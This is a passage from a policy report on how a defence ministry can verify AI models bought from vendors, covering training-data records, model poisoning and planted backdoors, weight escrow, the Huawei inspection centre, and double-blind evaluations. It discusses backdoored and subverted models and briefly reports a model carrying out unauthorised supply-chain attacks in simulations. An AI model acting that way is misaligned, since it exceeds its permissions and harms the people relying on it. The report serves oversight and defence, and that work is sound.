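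A good data record would contain the source and date of each text, the model that generated any artificial text, and every filter or change the vendor applied. The vendor would keep it in storage that nobody can overwrite and require several people to approve changes. The record is most useful after someone finds a problem. If the ministry discovers that version 2 writes insecure code, for example, the vendor can look for the data responsible.

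Checking the training data beforehand can also help. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model screen random samples of training data, and some of the samples it rated most suspicious had been planted. But Banerjee and Aarne describe other research in which an AI screener failed to pick out planted data even though the researchers had told it exactly what to look for.

The vendor can also sign each copy of the model it already saves during training, along with that copy's data sources, settings and test results. A checker can then see whether somebody swapped in a different model between stages. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like a record of every training step, but expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

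The ministry can't check the record by repeating the training. As Aguirre and Millet explain, the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and retraining a large model would be very expensive. Evidence therefore has to come from the original training run. Their hardware-signed record shows this is possible for fine-tuning, but in 2024 it did not cover training from scratch, and no third party had audited it.

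Insider controls are meant to stop an employee from altering the model alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that work on different data filters, logging every change to the filters, and occasionally inserting known bad samples to check that the filters catch them. Separating the teams slows work down and leaves a few people with most of the knowledge.

These measures protect the vendor from outsiders and disloyal staff better than they protect the ministry from the vendor. If two managers must approve a change, a rogue engineer can't make it alone. But if the company's leaders want the change, both managers may sign, and the ministry will receive a valid record of a model with undisclosed behaviour. A hardware-signed record would be harder to fake, but the vendor owns the training machines and could attack them, just as a customer could attack a server in its own building.

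### Four recommendations to the US government

*AI Integrity* recommends four policies:

1. Exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison models. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for AI developers with large federal contracts.
2. Voluntary security standards from NIST, with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, and the highest against states that might spend nearly $1 billion.
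3. A centre run by the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies, data centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks. Companies would need legal protection, because antitrust law may not clearly allow them to share details of attacks such as data poisoning.
4. Three government research programmes, on detecting subverted models, securing the infrastructure that trains and runs them, and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

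In the Anthropic litigation, neither side showed whether the department's tests would catch a planted flaw. The exercises could supply that evidence. Banerjee and Aarne want the private firms to attack copies of the training systems, so that a failed experiment doesn't ruin a real model. If defenders found 20 out of 20 planted flaws, the evidence would still be modest, because the calculation used for clean tests would only put their miss rate for that kind of flaw below about 14%.

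Foreign customers would benefit less, because the results would be classified and the participating companies would receive only anonymised lessons. The standards would probably help foreign ministries more, because the ministries could cite them in their own contracts. Banerjee and Aarne want those standards to cover proof of which model and standing instructions are running, and of which published rules the vendor used to train the model.

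### Why every new version reopens the question

Test results apply to the version the ministry tested. Version 2 may come from different data, engineers and training runs, so a clean record for version 1 is only weak evidence about version 2. The ministry can reuse its prompts, staff and tools, but it has to rerun the tests and ask for new training records.

The prompts also lose some of their value each time a ministry complains about a failure, because it usually has to show the vendor an example. The vendor can then fix the general problem or just train the model to pass that example. Either way, the prompt is no longer independent evidence about the next version. If testers disclose 200 of their 3,000 prompts, they need to replace those 200 before they can calculate the next version's failure rate in the same way.

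If full acceptance tests take four months and the vendor releases a new version every three months, the ministry must either skip versions or test less thoroughly. An urgent security fix makes the choice harder, because delaying it leaves a known weakness in place, but approving it quickly could introduce a new weakness that fuller testing might have found.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend precautions that don't depend on the model being free of hidden behaviour. The ministry can restrict a model to narrow tasks, run it where it can do little damage and monitor what it does. It can also buy from several vendors and have their models check one another's work. The ministry can do all this on an isolated network without the vendor's help. But the monitoring software may itself contain a backdoor, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to get their evaluation tools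 from a different source than the models they test.

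## Weights held in escrow

A ministry may fear that its vendor will withdraw a model, while the vendor doesn't want the ministry to have the weights. They might leave a copy of the weights with a third party, the escrow agent, who would give it to the ministry only in agreed circumstances. Businesses have long done this with ordinary software. No frontier AI vendor appears to have disclosed an escrow of its weights with a government, so the best evidence comes from software contracts and a few small experiments.

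### How software escrow works

A software customer usually receives a program that it can run but can't easily change. The vendor keeps the source code, the readable text that programmers edit. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the program still runs, but nobody can repair it without the source code. Escrow gives the customer a way to get that code.

VITA, the IT agency of the US state of Virginia, publishes model terms for public bodies. Under its *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), the supplier hires an escrow agent and deposits the source code, the documentation and details of every tool needed to work on the program. The supplier does the same for each new version, and the agent checks each deposit within 30 days. The customer can claim the deposit if the supplier goes bankrupt, breaks the contract or fails to support the program for 60 days. The customer then has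 a permanent licence to use the code and may share it with another company that takes over support. The service costs roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

An escrow deposit may be incomplete, so customers need it checked. EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow* describes the company's standard inspection, in which staff compare the supplier's signed inventory with the disks they receive but don't examine the code. Technical tests cost extra and need both sides' consent. A customer that pays only for the standard service could discover years later that the disks are useless.

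The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) calls release events "often the most contentious point of escrow negotiations". In EscrowTech's usual procedure, the customer asks for the deposit and the supplier has a set time, such as two weeks, to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until an arbitrator decides. Customers that can't wait may negotiate immediate release, with any dispute settled afterwards. The customer must then return the material and pay damages if the arbitrator finds that it had no right to the deposit.

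Releases from escrow seem to be rare. *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) cites this rarity, the short life of software and the limits on agents' liability as reasons to doubt that customers need escrow. Rarity is a weak objection, since people buy fire insurance that they never use. The other two matter more for AI models, which age faster than most software and would cost far more to lose.

### What changes with model weights

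Released weights could give a customer a working model it has never held before, whereas released source code lets it maintain a program it already has. The customer could copy and fine-tune the model the same day. An order to return the deposit would then achieve little, because the customer could send back the disk and keep a copy on an isolated network, and neither the vendor nor the arbitrator could tell.

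The agent would also be guarding something far more valuable than it is used to. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's article on military AI contracts, puts Anthropic's value at $380 billion in early 2026. Much of such a company's value depends on keeping its weights private. An agent that charges $2,000 a year and limits its liability could not come close to compensating the company for a leak.

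Weights are also of little use on their own. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* advises depositing everything that a reasonably technical person would need to run, maintain and modify the software. For a model, that includes the serving software, which loads the weights and handles requests, and its exact settings. The ministry would also need enough suitable GPUs, which an escrow agent can't store. If the serving software works only on chips the ministry doesn't own, the ministry may wait months for hardware before it can use the weights.

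The checks in VITA's terms would change too:

| Check | With source code | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The agent confirms that it can read the files and that nothing is missing | The same, but the list also covers serving software, settings, standing instructions and any safety classifier |
| Rebuilding | The agent turns the source code into a working program | Impractical, because retraining costs a great deal and produces different weights |
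| Comparison | The agent compares the rebuilt program with the one running at the customer's site | The agent compares hashes |
| Trial run | The agent runs the program in an environment like the customer's | The agent runs the model on suitable GPUs and compares its answers with recorded ones |

Commercial agents already sell escrow for AI. Escode's *What is software escrow* lists weights among the items a customer should have deposited, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* adds version histories and training data. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* distinguishes the deposit from the live system, which also needs GPU hosting and a service to answer requests. These sales pages are aimed mainly at businesses worried about a supplier failing. They show that agents will accept the files, but a defence ministry would need much stronger evidence that the arrangement works.

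### Keeping the model available

The most obvious purpose of escrow is continuity, because the ministry gets the weights and carries on if the vendor fails or withdraws. This deals with the customer's dependence on the vendor. That dependence is why a sovereign customer asks the four questions about completeness, permission, identity and hidden behaviour so insistently, but escrow for continuity doesn't answer any of them.

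Escrow adds little for a version the ministry already runs from its own files, as the US Defense Department did with Claude. It matters much more when the vendor runs the model in a cloud, or encrypts the weights under a key that the vendor must renew.

The nearest public example is Microsoft's April 2025 pledge to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal rights to use them if a court ever forced it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The company also promised to fight any such order in court. But The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not specify which code he meant. If the copies did not include model weights, a ministry could run the cloud software but not the models it serves.

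The hardest problem with continuity is deciding which withdrawals of service should entitle the customer to the weights. Suppose OpenAI discovered that a customer was using its model for mass surveillance and stopped the service. Under terms like VITA's, the customer could wait 60 days, complain that the supplier had stopped supporting the product and claim the weights. It would then have the model without OpenAI's classifiers, so the vendor's strongest sanction would have left it with fewer restrictions than before.

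The contract could exclude withdrawals for breach of the usage policy, but an arbitrator would then have to decide whether a breach had occurred, probably from classified records that the vendor can't read. In an ordinary software dispute, the arbitrator only has to find out whether the supplier answered its support calls. The threat of release would also give a ministry far more leverage than it gives an ordinary software customer. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows and Trustee Powers*, a 2007 law article, notes that vendors already fear customers will use that threat in disputes over support.

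### A reference copy and a sealed copy

A deposit can also help settle whether somebody altered a model after acceptance. For most disputes, the agent needs only the hash of the accepted version, which is much safer to store than the weights. Jin and colleagues propose that a provider publish the hash of its base model before it signs any fine-tuning contract. At that point the provider doesn't know what a particular customer will order, so it can't prepare a base model to attack that customer.

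A full copy is useful when the hashes don't match, because an examiner could compare the two sets of weights and perhaps learn whether the integrator loaded an older version or somebody fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals. The agent could also rerun logged requests on its copy, so neither side would have to rely on the other's rerun. Neither check would reveal requests missing from the log or settle whether a recorded request broke the contract.

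A sealed copy of the weights helps an outside examiner check for hidden behaviour. The escrow agent lets the examiner test the copy under controlled conditions and report the result, but never releases the weights to the ministry. As in the Cambridge audit design, the hash of the sealed copy must match that of the model in use.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial of this idea by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test code with questions about biology. OpenMined put both in a TEE, so that the institute couldn't copy the weights and Anthropic couldn't read the questions. After setup, the tests took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, and both it and the questions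 were already public, so the trial had no real secrets to protect.

The US government may be doing something similar on a larger scale. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review before release, during which companies would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit their own employees' access. These controls would protect a model while officials examine it, but they aren't escrow if the company keeps the only copy and no third party can release it.

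### Finding a neutral agent

The supplier usually chooses the escrow agent, which is tolerable when the worst outcome is a payroll program that goes unrepaired. Between a state and its supplier, the agent's location probably matters more than who pays it. An agent in the ministry's country has to obey that country's courts and police, so the vendor would still have to trust the ministry. An agent in the vendor's country could be ordered not to release anything.

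Timing could also be difficult. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US directive of June 2026 came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, one of the models it affected. A foreign customer relying on a deposit abroad would have needed the vendor to make it within those three days. VITA's terms allow the agent 30 days just to check a deposit. A vendor could deposit a model before launch, but its government might treat sending the weights abroad as an export.

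Microsoft's choice of Switzerland, which is outside both the EU and the United States, makes sense for the same reason. Still, a small state holding the weights of a leading American model would come under pressure from whichever side wanted them. The US Defense Department and a US vendor would have even more trouble finding a neutral agent. Both would want the copy to stay in the United States, where the government has emergency powers over companies. Hegseth threatened to use one of them against Anthropic in February.

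Split keys could reduce how much each side has to trust the agent. The vendor encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key into shares, so that opening the file takes some minimum number of them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a simple version, the key is 12, and a straight line starts there and rises by 5 with each step, passing through 17, 22 and 27. The vendor gets the first point, the ministry the second and the agent the third. Any two points are enough to work out the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines starting anywhere can pass through it. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

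Because opening the file takes two of the three key shares, the ministry and the agent could open it even if the vendor had gone bankrupt, and a thief who robbed only the agent would get nothing usable. But two holders could also agree to break the rules, and once the ministry has the key, splitting it no longer protects the file.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further and proposes a way to keep the weights split among several hosts even while the model runs. The system keeps changing the parts in matching ways, so that parts stolen at different times don't fit together. On two open models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights, this added about 3% to response times and barely affected the output, even after 10,000 changes.

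Those models are tiny, and the design suits a defence ministry badly. The hosts must stay connected to each other, so the model couldn't run on an isolated network unless the ministry housed all of them, which would defeat the purpose. Any host could also stop the model by leaving. By the paper's own account, the method prevents anyone from inspecting the weights, so the ministry would give up its best chance of finding hidden behaviour in exchange for a copy it could not use alone.

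### Theft and age

Any deposit creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Escode's *Escrow vaults* describes an online vault closed to outsiders. Only the company's cloud team can maintain it, and each member has only the access they need. Those are good precautions against ordinary criminals, but a state that wanted a frontier model would spend far more on an attack than most escrow customers plan for, and it could recruit one of the few people with access.

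Physical isolation is safer. For a related problem, checking how a model was trained, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a data centre that both sides trust. It suggests improving chip security, limiting how much information can leave the building, and employing on-site staff who have little outside contact. It estimates that this would take one to six years to develop. A vault that only stores weights would be simpler because nobody has to run a model in it, but the escrow agent would have to run the deposited weights to check that they work.

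Frequent deposits keep the copy current but also mean more deliveries to protect. EscrowTech's customers typically make deposits quarterly. If a vendor withdraws just before its next deposit is due, the latest copy is already 90 days old. The ministry then waits 60 days to establish that support has stopped and another 14 for the vendor's objection period. If the vendor doesn't object, the ministry receives a copy that is 164 days old.

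That is slow for a military customer. A January 2026 memorandum by Hegseth, which Trope quotes, calls for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release". The D.C. Circuit made a similar point about frozen models when it upheld Anthropic's designation. Software contracts assume that products last much longer. The Defense Department's guidebook on intellectual property (DoD 2025) gives ten years as an example of when an escrow agent might release a deposit. GPT-2 is only seven years old, and researchers now use it mostly because it is small enough to experiment on.

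An old copy can still help keep essential work going while the ministry changes supplier. On that view, escrow gives the ministry perhaps a year or two, and it should decide in advance how to use that time.

### Stronger licence rights

A customer could instead buy the right to hold, run and retrain the model from the start. The US military came to want similar rights through its experience with aircraft. According to Trope, a 2006 government audit found that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport planes itself but lacked the rights to the technical data it needed, and that some suppliers refused to provide that data.

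In August 2025 the department issued a fifteen-page guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, in which Trope counts nine references to retraining. The guide lists weights among the data a programme may need, because they determine the ability to "maintain and retrain models" and to "modify the model's behavior". It doesn't settle who would do the retraining, or whether the vendor could object to its purpose. Trope gives the example of a model built for aerial reconnaissance that the military retrains to select targets and justify firing on them.

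That example shows how much a vendor would be selling. A right to retrain a model is in effect a right to remove its trained-in limits, which are the only limits that remain after delivery. Many AI companies would refuse. As Trope notes, they usually protect their models by keeping customers out of them altogether, and some would not bid.

DoD can't easily force vendors to grant more than the standard rights. According to its guidebook, it may ask for broader rights but can't make them a condition of winning a contract. Even a signed promise may not be enough, because the guidebook reports no known case in which the federal claims court ordered a contractor to hand over technical data or software. Escrow has an advantage here because the vendor has already handed over the deposited files, while under a licence alone it may still control them. The customer needs both a deposit and a licence,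 since a released copy is of little use to a ministry that has no right to run it.

Standard rights may not apply. Anthropic's agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction", which is exempt from the usual rules on data rights. The two sides can therefore negotiate their own terms, including an option to buy further rights later. DoD's guidebook suggests that the customer take early delivery of some material to test it, then gain wider rights if it exercises the option. For a model, that could let a ministry examine the weights for hidden behaviour years before it gained any right to retrain them. The vendor would still have to trust the ministry to do no more than examine them until then.

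### Openly downloadable weights

If the weights are public, nobody needs an escrow agent. The ministry keeps its own downloaded copy, which the vendor can't withdraw. Everyone has the same reference copy, and any examiner can test it.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, reports on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 use an existing open model, and four of those also train a model from scratch.

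NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights save customers from being locked into one supplier. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the chips that customers would need to run such models. The letter also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

The vendor also loses the technical means to enforce its usage policy. The US security think tank CNAS (2024) notes that a developer can't monitor an open model on someone else's hardware, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* adds that nobody can recall the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks governments can still apply export controls at certain chokepoints. That might give a government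 some influence over who can use a model, but it wouldn't restore the vendor's control.

Open weights don't end dependence on the supplier either. The Centre for Future Generations points out that Chinese models dominate open-weight use worldwide, while the leading American systems remain closed, so a European ministry could replace one foreign dependency with another. The new dependency would be milder, because China couldn't switch off a downloaded model. But Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, and according to a later CNAS commentary, draft export controls from Beijing may be a move in that direction. A ministry that insists on open weights would then have a model that nobody can take away but that becomes outdated, as a copy held in escrow would.

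## Inspection centres, cleared staff and outside evaluators

Someone has to read a request about 3,000 people's travel records and decide whether the contract allowed it. That person needs to see the ministry's secrets and find out what the request was for, and both sides have to accept the decision. No technical method can make this judgment alone. The closest public precedent is a British centre that inspected Chinese telephone equipment.

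### The Huawei centre

The Chinese manufacturer Huawei became a major supplier in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a network upgrade for the telephone company BT. As more operators bought its equipment, the government wanted assurance that this did not threaten national security. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government.

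According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned HCSEC, fully funded it and employed its staff. But the centre had a "primary obligation" to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Its managing director at the time had previously worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee warned of "the risks of Huawei effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to take over the centre, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre later that year and decided that the staff should stay with Huawei. One reason, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), was that Huawei's non-disclosure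 agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for outsiders. Another was that taxpayers might have faced liabilities if GCHQ had placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

Darroch recommended stronger supervision instead. GCHQ would lead the selection of senior staff, and a new board would oversee the centre. A GCHQ official chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. The other members include government officials, more Huawei managers and representatives of telephone operators. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, members try to reach consensus, but GCHQ has the final say. The government pays for a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Ernst & Young carries out the audit with security-cleared staff, who do not assess the centre's technical skill or whether the whole arrangement is a good idea.

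The audits mostly found small faults. In 2019, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the government and the operators did. In 2020, the hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests. The board found that these delays did no harm, but they show how an owner could slow an inspection without refusing any request.

### What the inspectors found

The centre tested products both separately and as parts of an operator's network. It completed 42 product evaluations and four network evaluations in 2019 with about 39 staff, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. This was enough to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre reported flaws to Huawei, the affected operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay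 giving Huawei the full details until British networks had dealt with it, as it did in 2019.

The centre had more trouble showing that it was inspecting the right code. Its engineers read source code, but telephone equipment runs a program that Huawei built from that code. To check that the two matched, the centre had to build the program itself and show that the result was equivalent to Huawei's version. It first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had sent only the parts of the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei finished supplying the full code in 2017, nearly seven years after the centre opened.

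The centre had the full code and found that Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same program twice. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some tools gave varying results. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that it could not be confident that the programs in British networks were built from the code the centre had examined.

The board's 2017 report was the last one listed here to conclude that the risks had been sufficiently reduced. The board first offered "only limited assurance" in its *Annual Report 2018*.

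| Report | Products matched to their source code | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | Risks sufficiently reduced |
| 2017 | None | Risks sufficiently reduced |
| 2018 | One, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | One, which no operator could install | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds, as a special project | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight builds, with a promise to cover all new releases | "No overall improvement" in engineering quality |

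Poor engineering was the other reason for the limited assurance. Software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release contained only six full copies, but still appeared to include code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The NCSC did not think the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, as Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) pointed out. The defects still worried the board because any capable attacker might exploit them and because Huawei had no credible plan to stop producing more.

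The centre found hundreds of flaws, and the board could offer even limited assurance largely because the centre's work had made the defects well understood, so it would be unfair to call the centre a failure. Assurance declined after 2017 partly because of what the inspectors had learned. That decline should worry a ministry less than the weaker evidence behind the earlier, more confident reports.

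The US government then did more to change the centre's work than either side of the original agreement did. In 2019 it put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which made it harder for the centre to get equipment. The centre moved to a separate company in November 2020, though Huawei still owned that company indirectly. Further US restrictions in 2020 made the NCSC doubt that it could give enough assurance about some future products, so it advised operators to stop buying them. The British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

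### From telephone equipment to models

A similar centre for AI models would avoid one of Banbury's problems, because it could inspect the same weights file that the ministry runs and confirm this by comparing hashes. The software that loads the weights would still need to be matched to its source code. Such a match provides no assurance about quality or security, as the board noted of telephone equipment.

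Model weights would be much harder to inspect than code. Banbury's engineers could point to an unsafe function and explain what was wrong with it, but nobody can yet do this reliably with weights. Darroch's review said that the flaws found by 2013 could be explained as genuine mistakes. That was reasonable, but someone planting a flaw would probably try to make it look like a mistake. Model inspectors would have the same difficulty telling whether a model's slightly worse performance on surveillance tasks was deliberate.

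They would also have less time, because a two-year cycle would be far too slow for a vendor that releases models every few months. Customised models would add to the work. In 2019, the centre had to analyse five versions of a Huawei 5G base station for four operators.

Companies have also opened their code to governments without a permanent centre like Banbury. Microsoft's Government Security Program gives officials controlled access to source code, and the Russian security company Kaspersky opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024, largely because the Russian government could put pressure on the company. An inspection that finds no problems can't rule out a harmful update later, which was also the US government's argument against Anthropic.

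All these programmes examine the vendor's product for the customer's benefit. Inspectors in Banbury did not check what British officials did with the telephone network. A centre serving the vendor would have to examine the ministry's records, and its inspectors would have to put the vendor's interests first while handling the ministry's secrets. A defence ministry seems unlikely to pay for that, although Huawei paid for something equally uncomfortable to keep its British customers.

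### Vendor employees with the customer's clearance

A less ambitious option is for the vendor to ask a few of its employees to get security clearances and work inside the ministry. They could find out things a classifier can't see. In the phone records example, they could ask whose phones they were, look for a warrant and find out what the analyst did with the model's answer.

Little is publicly known about what vendors' cleared staff see today. Anthropic's cleared staff had no routine role in running the delivered model, and OpenAI has not explained what its cleared staff may read.

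A cleared employee also answers to both the company, which pays the salary, and the state, which decides who may enter the building. At Banbury, GCHQ could veto appointments through security vetting even before it gained a formal role in choosing senior staff. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. In 2017, three people whom the centre had already hired failed vetting and had to leave. No evidence suggests that GCHQ misused this power. But a ministry with the same power could refuse to clear a sceptical inspector, or withdraw the clearance of one who complained, and it might not have to tell the vendor why.

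The vendor could reasonably worry that its employees will come to share the ministry's view of what is necessary. Hiring former officials would speed up vetting, but it would mean asking them to investigate their old colleagues. The ministry has the opposite worry, that an employee will tell the company about an operation or mistake a lawful operation for a breach and report it. If the ministry and the vendor are in different countries, the ministry would also have to consider whether the vendor's government might recruit that employee.

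Reporting back is harder still, because the employee could not lawfully describe a classified request to managers who have no clearance. A report of "no breach found" would reveal little, but even the words "breach found" might be classified if they confirmed that an operation had taken place. If the employee did report a breach, the company would have to decide whether to end a large contract on the word of someone it could not fully question. The company and the government would have to agree in advance on wording the employee may always use, and on who hears the case next.

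Checking 300 log entries a day at five minutes each would take 25 hours of work, or about three full-time inspectors. Finding out whether a phone search had a warrant could take much longer than five minutes.

Nuclear inspection partly avoids divided loyalty because its inspectors work for an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Ansari uses as a model for checking AI hardware. AI contracts have no equivalent body, so an inspector usually works for either the company or the customer.

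### Tests that neither side can copy

Outside evaluators are a possible compromise for the customer's questions. They are useful only if the vendor will let them test its model and they can keep the vendor from learning the tests. The 2024 pilot by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined explored how the parties could do both. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

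1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server that held their private material and a fake version of it.
2. A researcher used the fake versions to write the test code, without seeing the real model or questions.
3. Both organisations read the code and the rules for its use, then approved and signed them.
4. The model and questions travelled over encrypted connections to a TEE on Microsoft's cloud, which used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.
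5. The TEE ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The trial was tiny, using GPT-2 as the model and five rows of a public biology dataset as the test. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest reading and agreeing on code, which would presumably take much longer with real secrets and lawyers involved.

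The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a vendor would normally want to hide. The design relied on AMD's SEV-SNP, which researchers have since defeated with cheap physical attacks.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial, in which outside organisations tested a private Gemini model with private questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

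*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single H100. AVERI, an institute that studies how to audit AI, used reserve questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. They covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context.

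In AVERI's test, its staff read the model's answers themselves. This approach would suit a ministry better than the Cambridge audit design, which gives a single overall result.

The new design also lets each side hide parts of its code. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. In practice, removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering work, so the partners could not inspect or check all the code this way, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

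AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. Google's cloud supplied the machine, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the operating system in the TEE but couldn't rebuild an identical copy. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break a TEE's protection. TEE.fail had already weakened that argument in 2025 by extracting keys from Intel's TDX without the chip maker's help, and TDX protected the processor in this trial. Google has strong commercial reasons not to attack its own cloud, but a ministry that wanted to hide its tests from Google would do better to run them on someone else's machines.

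In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* argued that private tests of this kind would have to become much more efficient to suit the most advanced models. Trask and colleagues say that the hardware now adds less than 5% to the computing work, and that legal agreements and code review take up most of the effort. Both can be true, because the largest models need many GPUs and neither pilot used more than one machine. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST, the standards agency that runs CAISI, expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

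These trials give a ministry a way to keep its acceptance tests secret from a vendor that won't release its weights. The tests still consist only of questions and answers, so they can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Because they examine the vendor's model, the vendor learns nothing from them about how a customer uses it.

### Government AI institutes

Government institutes have more experience with secrets than most private evaluators. Anthropic has at times been in daily contact with the British and American institutes, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Institutes can also publish unwelcome findings. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations.

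But their access depends on the companies. The British institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It therefore can't check the training records that would be most useful in a search for planted behaviour.

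The institute's pay also makes recruitment harder. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up offers worth millions of dollars at AI companies to work there. A defence ministry could borrow some of this expertise instead of competing for the same people. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a foreign ministry might not receive the results it needs.

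An institute can't easily be neutral between a vendor and the institute's own government. If the British institute examined a British ministry's logs and found no breach, the vendor might wonder whether the institute would have reported one. For a customer in another country, the same institute would be a foreign government body. Either side could still find the institute's tests useful as evidence, particularly if it published its methods, but would be less likely to accept it as a judge.

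### Oversight within the state

Many states already have officials who check how ministries behave. These officials can sometimes see the facts that determine whether a use was permitted, such as a warrant or an order to strike. But they work for the state or the public, and the vendor usually learns only what they choose to publish.

In the United States, the Defense Department's inspector general can investigate waste and misconduct and reports to both the secretary and Congress. The office could help a vendor because it has cleared investigators and doesn't answer to the unit that ran the search. But under the Inspector General Act, the secretary can stop an audit involving operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. Congress must then be told. The vendor can submit a complaint but has no general right to see a classified answer.

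Legislators can also ask questions in public, as Warren did about the Defense Department's AI contracts. Committees that work in secret can learn more, but their members cannot freely share what they learn with a company. A committee would probably want to know whether a search of citizens' data was lawful, while the vendor also wants to know whether the search broke its contract, which may be stricter than the law.

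The Huawei board is a rare case of a vendor sitting with the officials overseeing its product. Huawei executives were members when the board unanimously agreed reports that severely criticised the company, and the board published its full analysis without a secret annex. That gives the reports more weight than either side could have given them alone. But Huawei was included because its own product was being inspected. If a ministry were being inspected instead, a vendor on the board would hear about the ministry's operation.

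Courts are the only part of the state that must hear both sides, and they can order a government to explain itself. The California court did this in Anthropic's case, and the sworn statements revealed much about how Claude was delivered. But that dispute was mostly about the vendor's conduct, and one about the customer's could depend on evidence the government refuses to disclose.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The contractors said the government had withheld knowledge they needed to do the work, and the government said that examining this claim would expose state secrets. The court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A vendor that sued over a suspected forbidden use might therefore get no ruling on whether it happened.
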